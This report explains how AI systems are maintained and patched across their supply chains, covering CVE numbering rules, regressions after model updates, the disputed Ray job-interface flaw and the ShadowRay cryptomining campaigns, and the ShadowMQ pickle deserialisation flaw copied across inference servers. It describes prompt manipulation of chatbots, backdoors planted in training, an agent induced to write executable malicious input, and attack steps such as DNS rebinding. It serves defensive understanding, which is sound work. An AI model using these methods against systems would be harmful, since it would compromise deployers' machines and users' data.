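# Security patching and maintenance of AI systems across their supply chains

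## What maintaining an AI system involves and who does it

Maintaining an AI system means keeping it secure and usable after its release. This includes fixing flaws, replacing parts with newer versions, testing those versions, and eventually retiring the system. Most of this is ordinary software maintenance, but the model at the centre of the system is the product of training, so nobody can fix it by correcting a line of code. The system's parts also come from many organisations, which change them on their own schedules. All the organisations, software, data and models that go into a system, from the training data to the running service, form its AI supply chain.

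### The parts of a company chatbot

An insurance company might have a chatbot on its website that answers questions about its policies. When a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, a filter checks the message for abuse, personal data and attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. A small model called an embedding model then turns the question into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software searches an index of the insurer's policy documents, stored in the same form, for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then combines those passages, the question and a standing set of instructions, called the prompt, into a single text.

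A tokenizer cuts that text into the numbered fragments that the language model works on. The model is a file of weights, the learned numbers (usually billions) that determine how it behaves. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. An inference server loads the weights and uses them to compute a reply on graphics chips, which it accesses through the chip maker's drivers. A last filter checks the reply before the customer receives the answer about her pipe.

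Hardly any insurer makes all of this itself. The work typically divides like this:

| Part | Usual supplier | Who puts a new version into the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Model developer, often by way of a model hub | The host, or whoever downloaded the weights |
| Embedding model | Model developer or open-source project | The host or the integrator |
| Search index | Integrator, from the insurer's documents | Integrator or insurer |
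| Prompt | Integrator or insurer | Integrator or insurer |
| Filters | Cloud company, model developer or open-source project | The cloud company or the integrator |
| Inference server | Open-source maintainers | Whoever runs the machines |
| Drivers | Chip maker | Whoever runs the machines |

The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The integrator assembles the parts, and may be an outside firm or the insurer's own IT department. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, write software that anyone may use. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a website where people download weights. One company can hold several of these roles, and European Union law defines them differently from this report.

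How an AI model is maintained, and by whom, depends largely on where its weights are stored. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and the host can change it for every user at once. Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot update those copies. A chatbot can run on either kind of model without the customer noticing.

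According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, even a single filter has its own dependencies (software packages needed to run it) and its own update schedule. The guide also warns that having so many parties involved makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a failure.

### How an ordinary software flaw gets fixed

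Suppose a researcher finds that a certain malformed request makes the inference server run any commands the sender puts in it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has forbidden. She reports it privately to the maintainers, and they commonly agree on an embargo, a period in which both sides keep the flaw secret from attackers while the maintainers prepare a fix.

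The flaw also needs an identifier, so that the maintainers, the cloud company and the insurer know they are talking about the same thing. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international scheme, keeps a public list of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE, has its own number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are suppliers numbering the flaws in their own products.

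The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the authority closest to the product the first chance to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not act within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, that body must find another authority to number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A supplier that is not an authority can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme's secretariat. If the supplier will not apply or cannot be reached, MITRE accepts a request from the discoverer. An authority must publish the full record within 72 hours of making a number public, and preferably within 24. Because the number identifies the flaw, a flaw can have one even if no fix exists.

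The fix is often small. The maintainers find the faulty lines, change them (this change is the patch), run their tests and release a new version. The release does not change the insurer's systems, so somebody still has to install the new version on every machine that runs the old one. The server may be part of a ready-made bundle of software from the cloud company. The integrator may also have pinned it, meaning set it to stay at one exact version until someone decides to change it. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but also keeps old flaws in place.

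The insurer may not even know that it runs the program. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in another supplier's component with the products built on it.

Installing a new version does not always remove a vulnerability. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, give the example of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Newer versions have a safe mode against malicious code hidden in model files, but to stay compatible they still load files from older versions in the old, unsafe way, so an up-to-date library is open to attack through an old model file.

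Eventually the maintainers stop supporting a version. People keep finding flaws in it, and the numbering authorities should keep assigning numbers to those flaws, with a tag on each record showing that the product no longer receives fixes. The user can then upgrade, shield the old version from outside traffic, or accept the risk.

This routine is under strain because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a record 48,185 CVEs for 2025 and cites a forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. The research group Epoch AI counted only serious flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, and found more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the highest month before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of the increase may come from more people looking.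 The danger also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of reported flaws, since attackers use only a small share of them.

Still, participants at the July forum described backlogs and exhaustion, and most said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported, however, that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. The CVE Program has also drawn up a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, under which leading AI companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. The companies must notify the supplier before disclosing a flaw publicly and propose a fix where they can.

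### Why changing a model is different

Suppose the chatbot also has a different kind of weakness, where a customer can get it to ignore its instructions by wording a request the right way. An engineer will not find a faulty line of code to fix, because the behaviour comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers that were set by training on examples.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that retraining the model from scratch is the only way to be certain such a weakness is gone, because cheaper methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide it. Ordinary software patches don't guarantee a complete fix either, and the CVE rules have a provision for what an incomplete fix leaves behind, but someone can read the code to see why a patch fell short.

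Delivering patches to users is a separate problem, mainly for open-weight models. Phones and package managers have channels that push updates to users, but downloaded weights have none, as Zingg and colleagues point out. Users who run the weights offline may never hear of a new version, and if they have trained the weights further, it may not be compatible with their changes. With ordinary software, each installed patch leaves attackers one fewer target. But a model that will explain how to build a weapon endangers people who have never used it, and those who want the explanation will keep the old weights. Whoever hosts a model can replace it overnight, which solves the delivery problem but imposes a change that deployers did not choose.

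People in the field disagree on whether a weakness in a model's weights should get a CVE. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, compares such a model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed on the query without cleaning it. By the same reasoning, a model manipulated by a cleverly worded prompt is doing what training made it do, and the application should have limited who could query it and what they could ask. NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because the damage is in a particular file that people can identify and avoid.

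The CVE rules are less restrictive than this. They forbid an authority from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based only on the type of technology, including AI, and they define a vulnerability to include "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy. But they advise against assigning a number to a mere bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique, a description that fits most filters around a model. NVIDIA's argument seems stronger in practice, at least for tricks that work on nearly every model. A CVE is useful because it identifies an affected version and ideally a fixed one, and no fixed version exists for such tricks.

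A working group on AI reported to the CVE Board, which governs the CVE programme, that most issues arise in applications, not models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that most flaws that look specific to language models are conventional weaknesses in AI projects. The rest do involve the model. In Langroid, a toolkit for building AI agents, an attacker could induce the agent to write a malicious expression into a field whose contents the program then executed. A code change can fix such a flaw, but it has to satisfy several aims at once. Across 20 combinations of coding agent and model, the rate of successful first-attempt repairs was on average 10.8% lower for these flaws than for conventional ones.

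A change to a model can also break something that nobody meant to touch. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all the questions the old version got right. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this rate. If the old version answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 75, the new one may have gained 15 and lost 10, a negative flip rate of one in seven.

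Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Qwen3 also got a math problem wrong that Qwen2.5 had solved. The problem asked for the weekly income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The correct answer is $7,425, but Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting only one weekday. Sheng and Lu also tested the old and new versions in five such updates on a standard set of 164 programming problems. Depending on the update, the old version solved between 43 and 125 of them, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those.

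They then looked for warning signs that an answer was at risk, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. None worked best across all tasks and updates. The updates were whole new releases of fairly small models, so the rates are weak evidence about a narrow security repair. The same risk still applies, because any retraining changes weights that serve many purposes at once.

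### How much software lies underneath

The model is one of many parts of an AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) set out to measure the others in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They listed the jobs software does in building and running an AI system, from collecting data and training to serving answers and monitoring the machines, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. They then made sure every job had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version. The final list had 48 projects.

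The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing what those packages depend on, to the end of the chain, gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages behind them, which operators don't choose themselves, contain nearly four times as much, at 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million.

These figures are easy to overinterpret because they describe a complete assembly from raw data to running service. No insurer operates all of it, and one using a hosted model would run only a small fraction and depend on the rest without seeing it. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to general infrastructure, such as the software that packages and monitors programs. A bank or an airline with no AI would have much of that infrastructure too, and Cesarano and Monperrus did not measure a conventional system for comparison.

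The count is too low in other respects. It leaves out software that a program uses only while running, such as graphics drivers. For projects in C and C++, which are common in the fastest parts of the stack, it includes only direct dependencies. It also excludes weights and training data because it covers only software. The count measures lines of code, so it does not show how many packages contain vulnerabilities or how many of those an attacker could reach.

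### Four gaps

The same two researchers name four things that operators of ordinary software can do and operators of AI systems mostly cannot.

One task in maintaining an AI system is to verify that a component is what its supplier claims. Anyone can rebuild a well-prepared program from its source code and compare the result with the published version, bit by bit. But two training runs on the same data produce different weights, because the order of calculations on the chips varies and tiny rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps. If an intruder plants a backdoor during training, the checkpoint still has valid signatures, and different weights from a second run are not evidence of tampering. An insurer that receives a repaired model can therefore confirm that the file is the one the developer sent, but not how the developer made it. Methods for checking the training itself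 exist, but according to Zingg and colleagues they have worked only for models of about a billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models.

Versioning, as Cesarano and Monperrus use the term, is the ability to keep all the parts at versions that work together and to return to that combination later. It can fail in the insurer's search index, which holds numbers produced by the embedding model. If someone updates that model without rebuilding the index, the software compares the new model's numbers for the question with the old model's numbers for the documents, and the distances between them no longer mean much. No error appears as long as both lists of numbers have the same length. The search still returns the passages it ranks nearest, but these are now the wrong ones, and the language model writes a fluent answer from them.

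Rebuilding the index fixes the mismatch, but individual searches may still return worse results with the new component than with the old one. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures this effect query by query. Software projects keep a lockfile, a list of the exact version of every package, and Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent that also covers models, prompts and indexes. An insurer could start keeping such a list now, but it could not make a host continue serving a listed model.

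The third property, observability, is the ability to notice a change and find its cause. For example, within two weeks the integrator might rebuild the index, someone might tighten a filter and someone else might edit the prompt, and the answers might then get worse. The monitoring screens show normal response times and error rates. Complaints come in slowly, and by then nobody can tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index, filter and settings that produced it, and watching the stream of answers for shifts. They find neither practice in mainstream serving software.

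Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything later built from it. Suppose someone merges three open-weight models by averaging their weights, a second person compresses the result to run on cheaper chips, and a third publishes it under a familiar name. If one of the three original models turns out to contain a backdoor, nobody has a list of the affected copies. Signed records of what each model was built from could provide that list, but developers have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose what they used.

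Cesarano and Monperrus trace all four gaps to the randomness of training. That seems right for verification but less so for the others. A stale search index or an edited prompt would go just as unnoticed if training were perfectly repeatable. Those cases mainly lack record-keeping, which tools and contracts could supply without any advance in the science of models.

### Security fixes, behavioural updates and retirement

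A system like the insurer's needs three kinds of maintenance. The first, a security fix, removes a vulnerability. It is urgent because attackers may already know of the flaw, and it has a fairly clear test: the attack that used to work should now fail.

A behavioural update changes how the system responds, for example through a new model version or a rewritten prompt. It is usually not urgent, but no single test can show whether it succeeded, because one user may find an answer warmer while another finds it evasive. It can also cause regressions, in which something that worked before the update fails afterwards, and some of these appear only in use. The usual safeguard is a rollback, which replaces the updated component with its earlier version. This is possible only if somebody has kept that version and is still allowed to run it.

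Retirement means taking a component out of use. A maintainer ends support, a host switches off an old model, a hub removes a file, or the insurer shuts the chatbot down. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, lists decommissioning among the controls for both the design and operation stages. Planning for retirement during design makes sense because the insurer can still choose parts that it will be able to replace.

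These kinds of maintenance overlap in practice. A stricter filter that stops an attack will also block some legitimate questions about burst pipes. When a host retires a model, the insurer has to move to another by a deadline, which also changes how its system behaves. When a developer withdraws an open-weight model, copies already downloaded keep running until each holder stops using them.

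## Ray: a reported flaw that its developer did not accept as one

Ray is open-source software that spreads computing work across many machines. AI developers use it for jobs too large for one computer, such as training a model or answering requests from many users at once. The American company Anyscale develops Ray and sells a hosted version. In 2023, security researchers reported that anyone who could reach a Ray installation over a network could run commands on it without logging in. Anyscale replied that Ray was designed to run commands and that users were responsible for blocking unauthorized access. Attackers were breaking into exposed installations that year and were still doing so in 2025.

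### How Ray runs code

Machines running Ray together form a cluster. One machine, the head node, receives work and distributes it to the others. A developer starts a job by sending the head node a web request containing a command, for example to run a training script. Ray finds machines with free processors and graphics chips, runs the command there and logs the output. The web service that accepts these requests also provides the dashboard, a page where the developer can watch the jobs.

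Ray does not inspect these commands. *Security*, a page of Ray's documentation, says that Ray "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install" and a look into cloud storage. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's control of a machine. A filter that did differentiate would be hard to build, because a job can be any program, and copying a folder of model weights is the same operation whether the owner or a thief does it.

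Protection therefore has to come from controlling who can send jobs. According to the documentation, this is the responsibility of "platform providers", who supply the machines and the network. The developers who write the jobs are responsible for running only code they trust and for deciding which jobs need separate clusters.

### The report and Anyscale's answer

In November 2023 the researchers published five CVEs for Ray. Anyscale had fixed four of them by the end of the month, when its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) appeared. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned the missing login. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of the CVE list, describes it as a way for a remote attacker to run any code through the job interface of Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0.

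Anyscale's main argument was that a vulnerability normally gives attackers privileges they did not already have. One of the four fixed bugs let a malformed web address run code through the dashboard, but anyone able to send that address could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job, so the bug gave them nothing new. On this view, the security boundary is the edge of the cluster, and anyone inside it is allowed to do anything. Anyscale therefore called the four problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and it considered the missing login neither a bug nor a vulnerability.

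Anyscale had also considered adding a login, but held back for fear that users would trust the login too much and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

Whether Ray had a vulnerability depends on whether one applies the rules of the cluster's owner or those of Ray's developer, Anyscale. No owner wants strangers mining cryptocurrency on a cluster, but Ray had no setting to forbid it, so owners had to use a firewall or a separate login service in front of the cluster. Anyscale applied its own rules, under which anyone who could reach the cluster had permission to use it. NVIDIA reasons similarly about manipulated language models.

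The CVE stayed on the list with a note of Anyscale's objection, which makes it a disputed CVE. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) points out that no version of Ray removed the flaw. Users had only advice on configuring the network.

That advice was not always easy to follow. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a post on Ray's user forum, someone running version 2.6 on a few machines with GPUs worried that any computer could connect to them and run code. The user had found no way to limit which network connections Ray listened on and lacked the administrator rights to set up a firewall. Large organisations can buy a platform that includes these protections. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, for example, provides network isolation for Ray clusters and requires users to log in to the platform before they can open the dashboard.

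### The attacks

The first known campaign ran from September 2023, two months before Anyscale's answer, to March 2024, according to MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024). It hit organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. The attackers ran a cryptocurrency miner on the victims' graphics chips and stole password hashes. The security company Oligo, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work, disclosed the campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay.

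In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers first sent jobs to Ray addresses across the internet. Each job contained a command to contact a server they were monitoring, so they could tell that any machine that made contact was open. They then submitted jobs that counted the machine's processors and graphics chips, and used Ray's scheduler to run their malware on every machine in the cluster.

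The attackers limited the miner to about 60% of the processors and gave it the names of ordinary system programs to avoid notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips at 0% use while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory were occupied. Infected machines fetched the latest version of the malware every 15 minutes from the code-hosting site GitLab, which removed the attackers' account on 5 November. Five days later the attackers were operating from GitHub, and when their repository there went down on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

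Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, a figure that other publications have widely repeated. It comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The attackers had not taken over that many servers. Oligo confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

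The growth since the first campaign is uncertain too. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the figure with "a few thousand" earlier servers, but a caption in the same article describes a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at roughly 20,000. Oligo sells software that protects running applications, so it benefits from concern about exposed applications. Still, even if only one in ten of the servers counted was real and open, there would be 23,000 of them.

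The attacks support part of Anyscale's argument. The attackers didn't need to exploit a programming error, and Lumelsky and Elbaz themselves describe Ray's behaviour as safe inside a trusted network. The method worked only on clusters that outsiders could reach.

Anyscale's worry that a login would give users false assurance looks weaker. People left large numbers of servers exposed in those years even though Ray had no login to rely on. The attackers sent their jobs without any credentials, so a login enabled by default would have stopped them. Perhaps some users would then have neglected their firewalls, but I know of no measurement of that.

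 By November 2025 Anyscale's own hosted service already used authentication of this kind.

### A second report, which the CVE Program rejected

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's article, Anyscale announced a login for the open-source version of Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described authentication as "a missing layer in Ray's security story". With the login on, every machine in the cluster, and every program that sends work to the cluster, must present a secret string called a token. Anyscale released the login in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November, two years after promising it, and left it off by default.

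The same day, VulnCheck, a security company and CVE Numbering Authority, published CVE-2025-34351 for that default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The complaint had changed since 2023, because Ray now had a login and the new CVE was about its being off by default. Such a report is not unusual, since security specialists have a standard category for insecure default settings.

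VulnCheck withdrew the number on 2 December, six days after it was issued, at the request of MITRE, which supervises numbering authorities, under the CVE Program's dispute policy. According to NVD's record, the number did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later version of the record adds that the number conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

There is good reason to consult the developer's security model. Command shells, databases and remote administration tools all run what an authorised user sends them, and each would need a permanent CVE if its intended use were ignored. But the rule also lets a developer narrow what counts as a flaw through its own documentation. In Ray's case, the rule applied to a default setting, which many users never look at.

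The CVE list is also inconsistent. It still includes Ray's lack of a login in 2023, as a disputed CVE that names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but it has no separate valid CVE number for the login that was present but turned off. A scanner that only compares version numbers could therefore pass a cluster running 2.52.0 with no token.

### A flaw that Anyscale accepted

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which Anyscale did accept as a flaw in the same job interface. It affected developers who run Ray on their own laptops. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how it worked.

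A web page open in the developer's browser might try to send a job to the Ray installation on the same laptop. To prevent this, Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent, the label with which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". But Firefox and Safari let a script on a page change that label. (Chrome does not.)

The attacker also had to use DNS rebinding to get past the browser's rule that stops one site's page from accessing another site's data. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the page, and then to the developer's laptop, so the browser treats the page and Ray as the same site. Just by visiting a malicious page or being shown a malicious advertisement, a developer could end up with an attacker's commands running on the laptop.

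SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports a severity of 9.4, almost the same as for the rejected CVE. In both cases, an outsider can run commands through the job interface. Ray had a barrier against browsers that failed, but it had never had one against other machines on the network. A developer that promises more protection can therefore end up with more recognised flaws.

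This flaw also shows a limit of the boundary that Anyscale drew in 2023. The laptop was inside the boundary, but its browser loaded pages from outside. Saglam recommends tokens even for laptops, because a malicious page cannot read or guess one.

On 17 August 2026, 264 days after the fix, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) and gave federal agencies until 20 August to act. Attacks may have started well before the listing. Anyone who had installed an update since November was already safe from the flaw, but Saglam warns that old versions survive in pinned dependency lists, in the images companies use to build new machines, and in notebooks (interactive coding sessions) that people leave running for months.

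### CISA's catalogue and its deadlines

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy. Attempts count as exploitation even if they only hit a honeypot, so a listing does not prove that anyone was breached.

The disputed flaw, CVE-2023-48022, meets the first condition, and two documented campaigns are strong evidence that it meets the second. Although it has the longer history of attacks of the two flaws, its NVD record in June 2026 carried no notice that CISA had added it to the list agencies use to decide what to fix first. The obstacle is probably the third condition, since no version of Ray removes the flaw. It might still qualify, because CISA also accepts taking a product off the network as a remedy when it can't be updated, and turning on token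 authentication might now count as a remedy too.

What a listing requires of an agency depends on Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June to replace two older directives. It asks whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives them partial or total control. The answers determine the deadline. This table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

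| Publicly reachable | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
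| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an intruder got in before the fix. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a recommendation that staff save the machine's memory before they patch it, because that evidence disappears when the power goes off.

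Suppose an agency runs a Ray cluster on the public internet without a login. The ShadowRay attackers automated their attack and gained control of whole machines, so by these criteria the deadline is three days even without a KEV listing. If the agency takes the cluster off the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days, because the directive lets deadlines change with the facts. In effect, this rewards the isolation that Anyscale has always recommended. What the agency should do by day 60 is less clear. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

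The directive binds federal civilian agencies, including for systems that others run on their behalf. They must start meeting its deadlines by 7 December 2026. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it, though CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory for cloud companies from the same date. A company that does not follow them by 7 March 2027 will lose its certification. The rules let a provider leave a flaw partly unrepaired if it has made the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically.

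Other private companies have no legal deadline, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* points out. The directive also requires nothing of Anyscale as Ray's developer, because it applies to organisations that run software. European Union law places duties on software makers as well.

It is uncertain whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA officials cited a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before,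 with a median time of 43 days.

Agencies also need to know whether attackers can automate an attack and how much control it gives them. *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that CISA had published ratings of these two factors for only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity, who wrote it, works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings for the rest.

CISA is now adding flaws in more of the software that AI systems run on to its catalogue. In September 2026 it listed flaws in LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models, and in Starlette, a Python web framework, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). In November it added a flaw in GPUStack, which manages graphics chips for running models. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) gives its deadline as 12 November.

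### Whether Ray now requires a token

Tokens were still optional in August 2026, but by mid-November they were the default for some clusters. According to Ray's documentation, a program that starts Ray 2.59 or later on a single machine automatically creates a token and requires it from then on.

When someone starts a head node by hand, however, Ray uses a token only if one already exists on the machine. Otherwise, it starts the cluster without a login and logs a warning. People who assemble clusters manually, like the forum user with the graphics machines, can therefore still end up with an open cluster.

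Version 2.61 closes this gap. According to Ray's development documentation of late November 2026, the login is on by default for every cluster, and the head node does not start without a token. Users can still turn the login off, but they must do so explicitly on every machine.

The rollout is gradual because every machine and program that connects to a cluster, including monitoring tools, needs the same token. If an operator upgrades without distributing the token first, parts of the system can no longer connect. The security fix also changes how the system behaves, so it carries the usual risk of regressions.

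The tokens' limits partly support Anyscale's old worry. Tokens never expire, Ray stores them in a plain text file, and they cross the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. According to the documentation, operators should use tokens in addition to network isolation and not rely on them alone. A new default also affects only those who upgrade, so a cluster that someone set up in 2023 and forgot will not change.

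### Counts of exposed and unpatched AI systems

The problem extends beyond Ray. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) exposed to the internet. Only 2% of them, around 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server responds to a web request.

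The other 98% are not necessarily open to abuse. A service can accept a connection and then check for a key inside the application, and some endpoints may be honeypots or public demonstrations. Mysterium VPN sells private network connections, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

Mysterium VPN's total is also hard to reconcile with Oligo's. Ten months earlier, Oligo had counted more than 230,000 exposed servers for Ray alone, six times as many as Mysterium VPN found for AI endpoints in general. Most of the Ray servers are unlikely to have disappeared in between, so the two companies probably counted different things. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how many AI systems an attacker could enter.

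eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite, which sells risk ratings of suppliers, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200. Because this is a share of companies, a firm with one forgotten server counts the same as a firm that never patches anything. The vulnerable software may also be unrelated to AI, such as an old mail server.

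Firms that rate suppliers usually rely on what they can see from the internet. They can mistake a patched machine for a vulnerable one if the fix did not change its version number, and they miss whatever is behind a firewall. To tell whether AI companies patch worse than others, one would need the same measurement for companies of similar size in other industries.

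## ShadowMQ: one flaw copied across several inference servers

In November 2025, Oligo described a flaw it had found in six inference servers. Unlike Ray, which is designed to run the commands it receives, these servers were only supposed to read messages, but a message could contain a command that ran as the server unpacked it. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, attributed the repeated flaw to developers copying code between projects.

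### How a message can run code

A large model often does not fit on one graphics chip, so an inference server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes continually send each other messages about new requests and finished results. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs.

To send an object, such as a list of requests, a Python program must first turn it into bytes, from which the receiver rebuilds the object. Python's built-in tool for both steps is pickle. It can handle almost any object because the bytes specify which function to call, and with what inputs, to rebuild it. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose a function that runs operating-system commands. The function runs while pickle rebuilds the object, before the receiving program can inspect the object and reject it. JSON, a common text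 format, doesn't have this problem because it can only express plain values such as text, numbers and lists.

Pickle is safe when a program unpacks only data it packed itself. The pattern Oligo named ShadowMQ combines pickle with a network connection that accepts messages from anyone. ZeroMQ's Python version makes this easy because its recv_pyobj function receives and unpickles a message in one step. Lumelsky points out that documentation rarely warns about this and coding assistants tend to repeat common examples.

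Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly part of production inference servers. It searched for ZeroMQ's standard greeting, which is the same whether or not the program behind it uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers was probably lower.

### How the projects responded

Oligo first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models, and then looked for it elsewhere. In SGLang, a popular open-source inference server, the vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", which is another inference server. Modular's Max server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is strong for SGLang and Max. For Llama Stack and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Lumelsky shows nearly identical code but names no source for it. That code may not have been copied, since two developers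 who use recv_pyobj will write much the same line independently.

By November 2025 the six projects had responded as follows, according to Lumelsky and, for vLLM, the project's own advisory:

| Project | CVE | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Nothing in the old engine; a newer engine without the flaw was already the default |
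| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | The server checks a signature before unpickling |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a compact format for plain data, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None for this flaw | – | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | – | No fix |

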